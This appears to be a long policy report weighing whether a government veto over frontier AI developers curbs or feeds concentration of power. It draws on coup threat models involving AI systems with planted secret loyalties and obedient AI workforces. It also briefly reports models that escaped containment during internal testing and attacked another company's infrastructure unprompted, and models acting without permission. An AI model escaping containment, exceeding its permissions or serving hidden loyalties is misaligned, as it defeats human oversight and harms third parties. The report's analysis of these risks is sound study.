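# Whether a State Veto over Frontier AI Developers Checks or Enables Concentration of Power

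## What a state veto over an AI developer is, and whose power it is meant to limit

A state veto is a government's legal power to block a particular company decision, such as selling the business, closing a plant or releasing a product. This report concerns vetoes over frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some people want governments to hold this power because a handful of unelected executives may soon control systems strong enough to overpower the institutions that should restrain them. Others fear that a veto would give a president or prime minister control of the same systems. A third camp would accept a veto if a legislature fixed its limits in advance. All of them want to prevent power concentration, in which a few people can act on a whole society without effective checks, but they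 disagree about which people pose that risk.

The dispute stopped being hypothetical in 2026. In June the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models because it feared that their safeguards against misuse were too weak. By 3 July it had lifted them, according to a Reuters story carried by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网科技 (2026) in *OpenAI提议美政府持股引发关注 Anthropic被曝尚未进行类似讨论*. On 29 September President Donald Trump and the heads of the industry's largest companies signed a "morally binding" commitment to internal controls. It leaves audits to the companies' own boards and, Görgen (2026) complains in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, names no public authority that could receive reports or impose sanctions. Three weeks later VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, described the leading companies as building a national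 structure to govern themselves. On 19 November Anthropic sold shares to the public, while its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The sale prompted Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, to ask who gets to say no when profit and mission conflict.

### Where a veto comes from

One kind of veto, an ownership veto, is built into the company through a golden share or a clause in its charter. A golden share is a special share, usually with no claim on profits, that lets its holder veto specified company decisions. A charter clause can grant the same power. Hult (2025), in *With his ‘golden share’ in U.S. Steel, Trump turns to a mechanism*, traces the term "golden share" to Britain in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government was selling off state enterprises and wanted to keep some say in how the buyers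 ran them. Britain still holds golden shares in Rolls-Royce, BAE Systems and two Babcock dockyards, and in 2025 it acquired one in Royal Mail as a condition of the company's sale to the Czech group EP.

A minister or an official normally exercises such a share. They can use it only when the board proposes something on the list, which they then approve or refuse. If the two sides go to court, the judges read the company's articles much as they would read a contract. They decide whether the proposal was on the list and whether the right person refused it, but generally not whether the refusal was wise. The veto lasts until the government gives up the share, the share's own terms end the veto, or a court finds that it conflicts with a higher law. The European Court of Justice did this in the early 2000s, when it held that several governments' golden shares restricted the free movement of capital.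 Britain had to give up its share in the British Airports Authority, and Spain gave up its special rights over telecoms, banking and tobacco businesses.

The United States adopted golden shares late, through its power to review foreign acquisitions for security risks. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) conducts these reviews. Companies often win clearance by signing a national security agreement, a binding contract in which they accept conditions. Trump's golden share in US Steel came from such an agreement in June 2025.

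A regulatory veto comes from public law and binds a company whether or not the state owns any of it. How it works depends on how much detail the legislature put into the law. The European Union's AI Act is a fairly detailed example. It puts the European Commission in charge and sets out the duties of companies that supply general-purpose models. Where the Commission considers it necessary and appropriate, it may ask a supplier to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that ignores the request faces a fine, which the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase. The Act creates no licence, so the Commission acts on models already on the market rather than approving them beforehand. To end the power permanently, EU lawmakers would have to amend the Act in public.

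In other cases the legislature has set few rules and left the rest to the executive. The US Commerce Department can send a company an "is-informed" letter saying that a named item now needs an export licence, based solely on the department's own judgement of a risk. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the statute companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies, so a company has to argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. The president's power to block a foreign acquisition after a CFIUS review is even harder to challenge. Congress barred the courts from reviewing the president's action, and when a federal appeals court did intervene, in a 2014 case about wind farms, it required only that the buyer see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to answer it. A discretionary veto of this kind ends when the executive changes its mind,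 which can happen quickly. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted a matter of weeks.

Speed of that sort is convenient for a company, and it also gives the company a reason to please the government. A firm that needs a licence, or the lifting of an order, may well do something unrelated to get it. A government that can make a company do something it otherwise would not, by threatening to refuse what the company wants, has affirmative leverage. This leverage is easiest to use where no court will ask for reasons. US presidents can also make demands outright under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets them direct private industry for national defence, but affirmative leverage needs no such law. Companies can also influence the government. Regulatory capture is the bending of a public power to serve the firms it is meant to restrain, as when an established developer persuades a licensing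 office to keep its rivals out.

### What governments hold in late 2026

No golden share in Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind has come to light, and no completed federal holding in a frontier developer had surfaced by early December. The US government does own stakes in other companies. Jackson's *Of Golden Shares and Godwin’s Law* (2026) lists a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel and holdings in several dozen others. Wu's *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (2026) describes proposals for government stakes in AI developers, including a Senate bill to claim half of each large firm and an offer of shares from OpenAI. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

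China may already have a state veto over an AI developer. Since the early 2010s it has used "special management shares", which give state-backed entities authority over key decisions without full ownership. Hult names the microblogging service Weibo and the livestreaming platform Kuaishou as examples, and adds that the state has reportedly taken small stakes in units of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. These last three groups also train large AI models, but a stake in one unit does not necessarily give the state authority over the people who train them. Foreign state funds also own ordinary shares in American developers. Anthropic, for example, named Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority among its investors in September 2025. These shares carry no special veto, and other shareholders cannot outvote founders who hold 50.1%.

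For now, private individuals hold the formal right to say no inside the American companies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests with those of the people it affects and with its stated mission. A trust designed to have five members with no financial interest in the company appoints and removes four of its seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule giving the board the final decision on whether to release a dangerous model.

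A non-profit foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's business and can appoint and remove every director. Chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

That committee's authority to stop a release comes from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, when California's attorney general set conditions for not objecting. The resulting memorandum spells out the authority. A public official thus used a power of refusal to secure a veto that a private body holds. Neither side of the main dispute usually has this arrangement in mind. It is unclear how well it works. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, but she points out that many of the foundation's directors also sit on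 the board of the company they oversee.

### Why rulers have needed other people

All the camps draw on much the same threat model. Its fullest statement is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025. Forethought is a research institute that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI. In the paper, an AI-enabled coup is a seizure of illegitimate power by a small group that uses AI in place of human supporters. *AI-Enabled Coups* starts from the fact that every previous ruler, even a dictator, has needed soldiers to carry weapons, officials to carry out orders and a workforce to keep the economy going. Any of these people may refuse, resign, strike or talk to a journalist, so power stays somewhat spread out even where the constitution does nothing to spread it.

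Davidson explained how military coups work in an August 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 46). In a military coup, officers use force to replace the government suddenly. Following Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson treats this as a problem of expectations. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, and each wants to be on the winning side, so each acts on a guess about what the rest will do. The plotters capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals are with them, and wait. If nobody contradicts them, the announcement starts to come true. A tenth of an army can win this way even if the other nine tenths would have preferred the old government, because they do not know that they agree with each other.

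An executive coup is slower. A sitting leader packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists until no check on their power remains. This is the extreme form of democratic backsliding, in which an elected government gradually weakens the courts, media and rules that limit it. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but was widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020.

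In both cases the plotters need a lot of cooperation, both to take power and to keep it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society stopped cooperating. AI that could do the work of soldiers, censors, tax officials and engineers would remove the need for that cooperation. American soldiers today are strongly attached to the Constitution and expect the same of their comrades. A robot that fully replaced a soldier would obey whomever its makers built it to obey, and Davidson thinks current law might permit them to make it simply obey the commander-in-chief. He also argues that the plotter would win with only a tenth of the machines if the rest were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

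Forethought divides the danger into three risk factors. The first is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to an institution's leaders, which can arise without anyone planning a coup. A company might replace its senior engineers with systems that follow any legal instruction, because further ethical limits would slow the work. During a confrontation with a rival power, a head of state might insist that military robots obey him, and the army might deploy them in a hurry with no clear rule for what happens when his orders conflict with the law. Part of the trouble is that such leaders have legitimate authority, so it is reasonable to build in obedience to them. It is much harder to specify what a system should do when two authorities disagree about the law, or when it is unclear whether an order is lawful.

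A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its declared purpose. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to benefit, especially one who has already automated the jobs of employees who would have noticed. They particularly worry that if AI systems help build their successors, a loyalty planted in one generation could pass to the next, and eventually into systems that an army checks carefully before buying. Inspectors might miss it because the company's AI is stronger than theirs, or because the company does not show them enough. In April 2025, the three researchers did not think the danger was immediate, and judged that it would be very difficult to plant such a loyalty in a prominent system without anyone noticing.

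Who should do the inspecting is a political question. *AI Integrity*, a June 2026 policy paper, calls for independent oversight to keep the systems that governments buy free of foreign influence and domestic capture. But it also warns that official tests for ideological bias easily become political, because somebody has to decide what counts as neutral. A veto based on a loyalty test would have the same problem.

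The last of the three factors is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Costs are rising so fast that few organisations can stay at the frontier, and a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull well ahead of the others. A government might also merge the existing projects into one. Within a single project, access could shrink to a few people as dangerous capabilities become restricted and AI takes over the researchers' work. A chief executive could demand unrestricted use in the name of productivity, or a president in the name of national security. Companies already use models internally for months before release, and once AI accelerates research, a lead of months could be an enormous advantage. Someone with that advantage could design weapons, break into military computers or outmanoeuvre every opponent in ordinary politics.

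*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds an economic version of the same point. If growth keeps speeding up as an economy gets larger, a small initial lead widens even when everyone is on the same growth path. Power can also become concentrated without anyone intending it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own unreleased systems, distinguishes a deliberate coup from an unintentional seizure of power, in which governments come to depend on a company's AI for critical strategic work.

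### One threat model, two targets

Three kinds of people could exploit all this, each with a different advantage. Heads of AI projects control how the systems are developed. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, a company has automated its workforce and built a vast industrial base. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the company's robots make drones, which he uses against military and political leaders. Heads of state have legal authority over the armed forces and the civil service. In another scenario, a leader centralises AI development on national security grounds, keeps the best systems for himself, uses them to win elections, prosecutes opponents selectively and dissolves the legislature. Military officials have weapons and security clearances. In a third scenario, a group of officers hacks the AI adviser that most of the army relies on, so that it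 tells everyone at once that the coup already has broad support.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's recommendations also support both a state veto and a company veto. They want governments to increase their oversight of AI companies, and they suggest that regulation could require approval before certain dangerous developments or deployments. People who fear the companies can cite this as support for a regulatory veto. But the recommendations also include contracts between companies and governments that give both parties "the power to veto particularly dangerous projects or deployments", which they consider an especially promising tool. A company's terms of service could limit what officials may do with its systems, and a government could not change those terms alone. On this account, a developer's ability to refuse the state is half of the safeguard. A veto held only by the state provides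 just the other half, and it may take away the developer's ability to refuse if officials can use it to pressure the developer into doing what they want.

They are even more wary of a government that combines all frontier development into one project. No outsider would then understand the technology well enough to check the project for secret loyalties. Fewer people would have access to the best systems, and the army and the civil service would depend on a single supplier. They grant that one project could ease the race between companies, invest more in safety and guard its models better against theft. They advise against centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and in that case they want legislators and courts, and ideally allied countries, to oversee the project alongside the executive. For the same reason, they want information about AI companies to reach representatives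 of every major party. It matters a great deal to them whether the government overseeing a company is one office or several that can block one another.

### Objections and later estimates

An obvious weakness in any such plan is that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup may be strong enough to remove the safeguards first. Forethought concedes that this could happen to many of them. One reply is that many people who would take power if it fell into their hands would not set out to dismantle a working system of controls to get it. Another is that some safeguards could not be removed without someone else's consent. Neither offers much protection against a determined and popular head of state. Forethought's researchers are more hopeful, and believe that countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them started at once.

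*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises a more general doubt, that concentration by itself does not establish catastrophe or permanent loss of power. One also has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. This is a fair objection to the coup scenarios, but it has a reply. The means of correction are largely people who refuse, resign and leak, and AI could replace them. How convincing this reply is depends on how complete the replacement would be. While most soldiers and officials are human, the existing checks retain much of their effect.

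Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that taking hard power is much harder than people in AI safety tend to suppose. Steckler is criticizing scenarios in which rogue AI overthrows governments on its own account, and only part of the criticism applies to takeovers led by people. It weakens scenarios in which a company improvises an army or takes control of one by hacking, but it applies much less to a president who already commands the forces and only has to ensure that their replacements obey him.

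That difference matters for the veto because people who accept the threat model disagree about which actor is the most likely threat. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, worries about the leading company. The top developers are only months apart, but if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could put one company's systems ahead of everything that might defend against them, and the police and the army would have to rely on that company. She would require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law over the company, with a third party verifying both, but she does not ask for a state veto. A reader posting as Linch replied that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, with the executive branch controlling both the releases and the aims that companies train into their models, and that this would create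 its own power concentration problem.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published under a pseudonym in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, is the most explicit attempt to quantify the disagreement. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes through a company leader alone come to about 8%. These figures come from gut estimates passed through a simple model and have wide ranges, so the exact values are unreliable.

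The 8% estimate is low mainly because a company would have to overcome its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. Because the estimate already assumes state power over AI companies, it is not evidence that such power is unnecessary. But that power is no obstacle when the head of government and the company are partners. A leader who could block the company's next sale or release would also have a way to pressure a reluctant partner into cooperating.

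## The case that a veto checks unaccountable private power

Supporters of a state veto object to the power company executives already have to decide how fast AI advances and when a model is safe enough to sell. Few of them use the word "veto". They ask for public shareholdings, licences or approval before release, any of which could let a government block something a developer wants to do. They might cite the danger of an AI-enabled coup by a company's leaders, but they also worry about lost jobs, accidents and AI systems that escape human control.

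### Decisions that no voter can undo

The democratic-accountability argument starts from the principle that people who can impose serious harm on everyone should answer to someone the public can remove. Its factual premise is that the heads of frontier developers can impose such harm and don't answer to anyone the public can remove. If both premises are true, some publicly accountable body should be able to overrule these executives. A veto is a fairly mild way to arrange this, because the company still decides what to propose.

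Much of the evidence for the factual premise comes from inside the companies. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Nolan (2026) reported both statements in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. They are personal judgements, and nobody can measure such a probability. Even so, people cannot opt out of the risk Hubinger describes the way they can usually refuse to buy a product they distrust.

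The argument would hold even if executives always chose well. Jasper Jackson argued in the headline of a September article for the publication Transformer that scrapping Astra 6.1, an OpenAI model, looked like a good decision, but that OpenAI shouldn't be the one to make it.

Senator Bernie Sanders has turned the argument into a bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, whose text he released in June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax, paid in stock, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, giving the federal government half of each company. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), a fund would hold the shares under a seven-member board appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The fund could not sell the stock or use its money to bail out AI companies. Each year Congress could spend 5% of the stock's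 average market value on payments to the public and on services such as health care and housing. Sanders expects the first payments to be about $1,000 a person. He estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion, according to Cappelletti (2026), *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*.

Sanders wants the public to have votes in AI companies as well as money from them, though the money has attracted most of the attention. He told reporters that public control of voting shares would let Americans prevent AI developments that would harm them, and that the fund's board members could work to stop decisions likely to cause widespread job losses. He said this went further than anything Sam Altman of OpenAI had advocated, because it would give the public "the ability to stand up and say no". An owner with exactly half the votes can defeat any motion that needs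 a majority but cannot pass one without help. In practice, the bill would therefore give the fund an owner's veto over whatever comes to a shareholder vote and a large say in who sits on the company's board.

The two halves of the plan are in some tension. Sanders said the annual payments would come from dividends, but conceded that many AI firms are not yet profitable. A fund that owed every voter a yearly cheque would have a reason to approve a profitable product even if it put people out of work. The bill also has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress, although President Trump has spoken favourably of giving the public a stake in the companies.

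A deeper difficulty is that "everyone" includes people outside the United States. A Kenyan or a Brazilian can remove neither an American president nor the head of Anthropic. For most of the world, a US veto would replace one decision-maker they didn't elect with another. It would protect them only if American voters happened to want the same protection. Supporters can reasonably reply that some accountability is better than none, but that claim is weaker than the principle they started from.

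### Internal checks that give way

The second argument is that a company's own arrangements cannot take the place of a veto held outside it. A company could give the final say to a board, a trust or a non-profit parent with a duty to the public. According to this argument, such a body is a real check only if the people it restrains, and the investors who would gain from weakening it, cannot rewrite its powers or override its decisions, and at the leading developers they can.

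The usual example is OpenAI in November 2023. The non-profit board that controlled the company used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within days. Two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had joined the board hoping that OpenAI's structure might become a model for others. In an essay for The Economist the following May, they concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called on governments to build effective regulation (Toner and McCauley, 2024). They were on the losing side, so they are hardly neutral, but events support their conclusion, because the directors used the strongest power they had and still could not keep Altman out.

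Anthropic relies instead on the trust that appoints most of its directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a large enough supermajority of stockholders can amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises over time as the technology grows more powerful. Anthropic presented this as a failsafe in case the trustees went wrong. That is a reasonable concern, since voters cannot remove a trustee either, but the provision leaves the final decision with the company's owners. Commitments about conduct can be even less durable. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks.

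OpenAI's present safeguards may be harder to undo, because they rest partly on its 2025 agreement with state attorneys general. One critic told Fortune (2026) that it would not be surprising if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, should the structure get in the way of selling shares to the public. The attorneys general could refuse such a request, whereas a company can drop a purely voluntary commitment without asking a public official.

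David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October 2026 also bears on this argument, though it doesn't fit as neatly as supporters might like. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his essay in The Atlantic, which said that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". The company releases a product, looks for problems and improves its guardrails. Robinson argued that this method guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

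Robinson was well placed to see whether the company's procedures worked, but he blamed its culture and said explicitly that the trouble was not a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). A veto is a rule that can stop a careless company from releasing a particular model without making its staff careful about the next one. Supporters of a veto can partly answer this objection with Robinson's own comparison. He wants AI companies to work with the rigour of nuclear plants, which regulators can shut down.

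### A race that no company can leave alone

According to the collective-action argument, even a company with sincere executives and a board that nobody could override would not slow down on its own. Every developer would be better off if all of them slowed down, but one that slows down alone loses its position to less cautious rivals and makes the world little safer. No developer can compel the others, so restraint has to come from someone who can bind them all at once.

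A simple game shows why good intentions may not be enough to make companies slow down. Two companies each choose whether to slow down or carry on. Each scores 3 if both slow down and 1 if both carry on. If only one carries on, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Whatever its rival does, each company gains a point by carrying on, so both do, and each scores 1 instead of the 3 it would have scored if both had slowed down.

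Employees who left in 2026 describe their companies in similar terms. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in early September, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Benton's former colleagues felt trapped because they expected less conscientious people to replace them if they stopped.

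People who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees, and they have a decision to justify. Their evidence is stronger because people who stayed agreed with much of it. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right about how seriously Anthropic's staff take the danger. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In July more than 1,300 employees across the frontier companies had signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. Yet on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

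None of this settles which game the companies are playing. Suppose a company that carried on alone would score only 2, because its leaders fear the technology and would prefer a joint slowdown even to winning. Each company would then slow down as long as it was confident that the other would too. They would need a reliable way to check on one another, and force would matter much less. Several chief executives have called for government oversight, which fits this version. Benton's view fits it too. Benton believes that engineers could build the machinery for a slowdown, but that political will and legal cover are missing, because companies that agreed to hold back together would risk antitrust liability. Benton proposes disclosure, incident reporting and independent assessment, but not a veto.

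Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, drew a different lesson from the same events in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter of 8 October (Bengio, 2026). He accepted that chief executives are constrained by shareholders, the profit motive and the race they believe they are in, but he rejected the race as an excuse. Altman had told the UN Security Council that "we have a choice in front of us". Bengio took the remark literally and argued that the companies could choose differently, and so could their employees, whom he urged to leave.

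Bengio's letter is strong testimony that self-government has failed, but he does not propose a veto. He does not expect sufficient regulation in time, even though the companies are asking for it. His alternative is LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that follows human safety instructions. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. The collective-action argument is somewhat weaker if, as he believes, a determined company could simply stop. But if he is wrong about that, employees who take his advice may leave AI development to people who worry less.

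### Why supporters turn to the state

The fourth argument is that only an elected government can hold an effective veto. Restraining every developer requires the right to give them orders and the means to enforce those orders. One company has no authority over another, and outside experts can inspect and publish but cannot compel. An elected government makes law for all the companies in its territory, has courts and police to enforce that law, and can claim to have been chosen by the public.

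OpenAI has endorsed much of this reasoning. *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which the company published in early June 2026, says that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone—must ultimately determine the rules" and that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one lab, company or special interest group. It also notes that the federal government has access to classified intelligence, which no private firm can replicate.

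The blueprint was more modest than those sentences. As MLex (2026) summarised it, OpenAI proposed to build on an emerging consensus in state laws, make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the government's main institution for frontier safety, and prepare the country more broadly for security and public safety problems. The state laws included ones from California and New York, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In September OpenAI went further and asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such a gate amounts to a regulatory veto if a public body decides whether a model has passed. By October OpenAI was also arguing, in *Democratic governance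 of frontier AI, part II*, that slowing frontier AI development would take both collective action among developers and government intervention.

An established company may support regulation because it hopes for regulatory capture, so its support proves little about whether the rules are wise. But OpenAI has admitted that frontier developers largely set their own rules for managing the most serious risks, and it describes the result as a fragmented system of private governance.

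Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much harsher version on 23 September. Their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety division and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

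A government with the authority to stop a company may lack the will to use it. When the bill appeared, Congress had done little, and Trump was resisting company heads' own calls for more oversight. A national veto also does not end the international race. Bengio recalled the American offer of 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control, which collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. Sanders's answer is to negotiate an agreement with China, modeled on Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That answer is coherent, but it means the plan requires Beijing's cooperation as well as a domestic veto.

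Some people accept the case so far but still do not want governments in charge. Landemore and Tasioulas, in *We need to democratize AI*, written just after Altman's return in 2023, called governments sluggish and always behind, and proposed making AI companies answer to citizens' assemblies. One Project's *How to Make AI* makes the race argument in almost the same words as the departing employees, but denies that any small group, including a nation-state, deserves such power. These are serious objections to letting a minister decide, but weaker objections to state power as such, since a company that ignored a citizens' assembly would have little to fear unless a government enforced the assembly's decision.

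### Whether ordinary law already does the job

Governments can already punish companies that cause harm. Victims can sue, prosecutors can charge executives who break the criminal law, and antitrust authorities can block mergers or break up a firm that has grown too dominant. All of them generally have to prove their case to a judge, which a discretionary veto would not require. Opponents of new powers can fairly ask what the existing ones lack.

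Timing is a large part of the case for a veto. Lawsuits and prosecutions mostly follow the harm, so they prevent it only when the threat of punishment deters people. Deterrence weakens as the stakes rise. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has little extra financial reason to avoid a disaster ten times worse than one that would bankrupt it. An executive who expected to end up controlling the state would not fear its prosecutors, and nobody would be left to sue if AI killed everyone.

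Courts can sometimes order a company to stop before it does damage, but someone first has to bring them evidence of the danger. Benton warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Judges also have no agreed hazard levels and matching safeguards to refer to, and the policy proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that this leaves courts less certain about who is liable. It adds that legal protections written for conventional weapons can shield AI companies whose models fail in military use.

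Antitrust law can speed up AI development, because it protects competition, which drives the race between developers. Breaking up a leading developer would reduce its chief executive's power, but it might also create two competing developers where there had been one. People who support a veto both to limit private power and to slow development will sometimes have to choose between those goals.

This reply establishes that some public power has to act before the harm occurs, but not that the power must be a veto. Congress could instead exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, or write standards that make liability easier to prove. The same policy proposal would put independent examiners inside the companies, much as the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories to oversee work as it happens. A veto becomes necessary if a company would go ahead even after being told of a danger.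 The employees' accounts of the race make that plausible, at least when a rival is close behind.

### What has to be true

To check private power, a veto must cover the decisions that create the danger. Most proposals concentrate on deployment, yet the incident that alarmed the industry most in 2026 happened before any release. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities internally, with reduced safeguards, when the models broke out of the systems meant to contain them and compromised the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. An official who could only block product launches could not have stopped the test. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would extend to development, whereas a shareholder's vote would rarely cover a decision to run a test. Any veto-holder would also need to know what was happening inside the company early enough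 to object.

Whoever holds the veto must also be accountable in practice. Voters choose a president every four years on many issues at once, and they cannot judge a refusal, or a deal made to avoid one, if they never hear about it. Under Sanders's fund, seven appointees would vote on the public's behalf, so it would matter greatly whether a president could dismiss them for voting the wrong way. They too should answer to someone the public can remove. A president who could use the veto in secret, against a company that could not challenge it in court, would not meet the standard of accountability that the veto's supporters set for company executives.

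## The case that a veto hands the executive a lever

Opponents of a state veto expect presidents to fall short of that standard eventually. They are an odd alliance of free-market think tanks that dislike state control of business in general, civil-liberties groups that have spent decades fighting government surveillance, and the heads of a few technology companies who would rather spread AI widely than have anyone guard it. They disagree about how dangerous AI is but agree that officials who can block a model's release will use that power to get things that have little to do with safety.

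### The government's head start

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, made the most forceful version of the argument in *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (March 2026). He argues that AI multiplies whatever assets and authority its user already has. A company starts with money and engineers, but a government starts with a monopoly on force, and AI would give it employees who never question an order.

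Patel uses surveillance as his example. The United States has about 100 million security cameras. If a model processes one frame from each camera every ten seconds, and each frame takes 1,000 tokens (the units in which models process input), one camera produces about 3.2 billion tokens a year. At ten cents per million tokens, processing them costs about $315 per camera, or a little over $30 billion for the whole country. Patel expects the price of a given capability to fall tenfold each year, which would cut the bill to about $300 million two years later. This estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the footage, and prices may not keep falling so fast. But his main point holds even if the numbers are far off. US agencies can already buy a great deal of personal data without a warrant, but they have lacked the staff to read it.

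A company that abused its models would also have to face the police and the courts. A president is restrained partly by his own officials, who may refuse orders or leak. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes how, unless the law required otherwise, the government could replace those officials with software that always obeyed, could not be deterred by the threat of prosecution and could do the work of entire bureaucracies.

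Opponents argue that a veto helps a president by giving him leverage to make companies do things they would otherwise refuse to do. Without this claim, the points above don't count against a veto, because the power to stop a model's release doesn't give him a model that obeys him, and a government can buy surveillance software without vetoing anything.

### A company that can still refuse

Patel gives two examples of useful disobedience. East German border guards did not fire on the crowds in 1989, and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov declined to report five incoming American missiles shown on his instruments because he judged the alarm to be false. If AI models take over such jobs, the company that trains them gains much of the power to decide which orders to refuse. One developer's refusal could then block some orders that once took thousands of individual refusals to block.

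The opponents' favourite example is Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over the company's ban on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. EFF, the digital-rights group, argued that companies must be free to set such limits without retribution as long as Congress fails to do so. A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes does not reassure these critics. Patel notes that the National Security Agency read the Patriot Act of 2001 as permission to collect records of every American's phone calls, and ran the programme for years under a secret court order.

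A veto gives a company more to lose by refusing the government, which could block its next product rather than just withhold a contract. Officials would not have to ban the product to apply pressure. Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg writes in his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that rivals copy innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable. If he is right, the threat of a slow review would be enough. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that the concessions officials extract may begin as safety measures and end as restrictions on speech.

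The civil-liberties groups are uneasy about relying on companies. In another article, EFF says it is good when chief executives do the right thing, but people's rights cannot reliably depend on it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, similarly argues that military targeting should not depend on one chief executive's moral fortitude.

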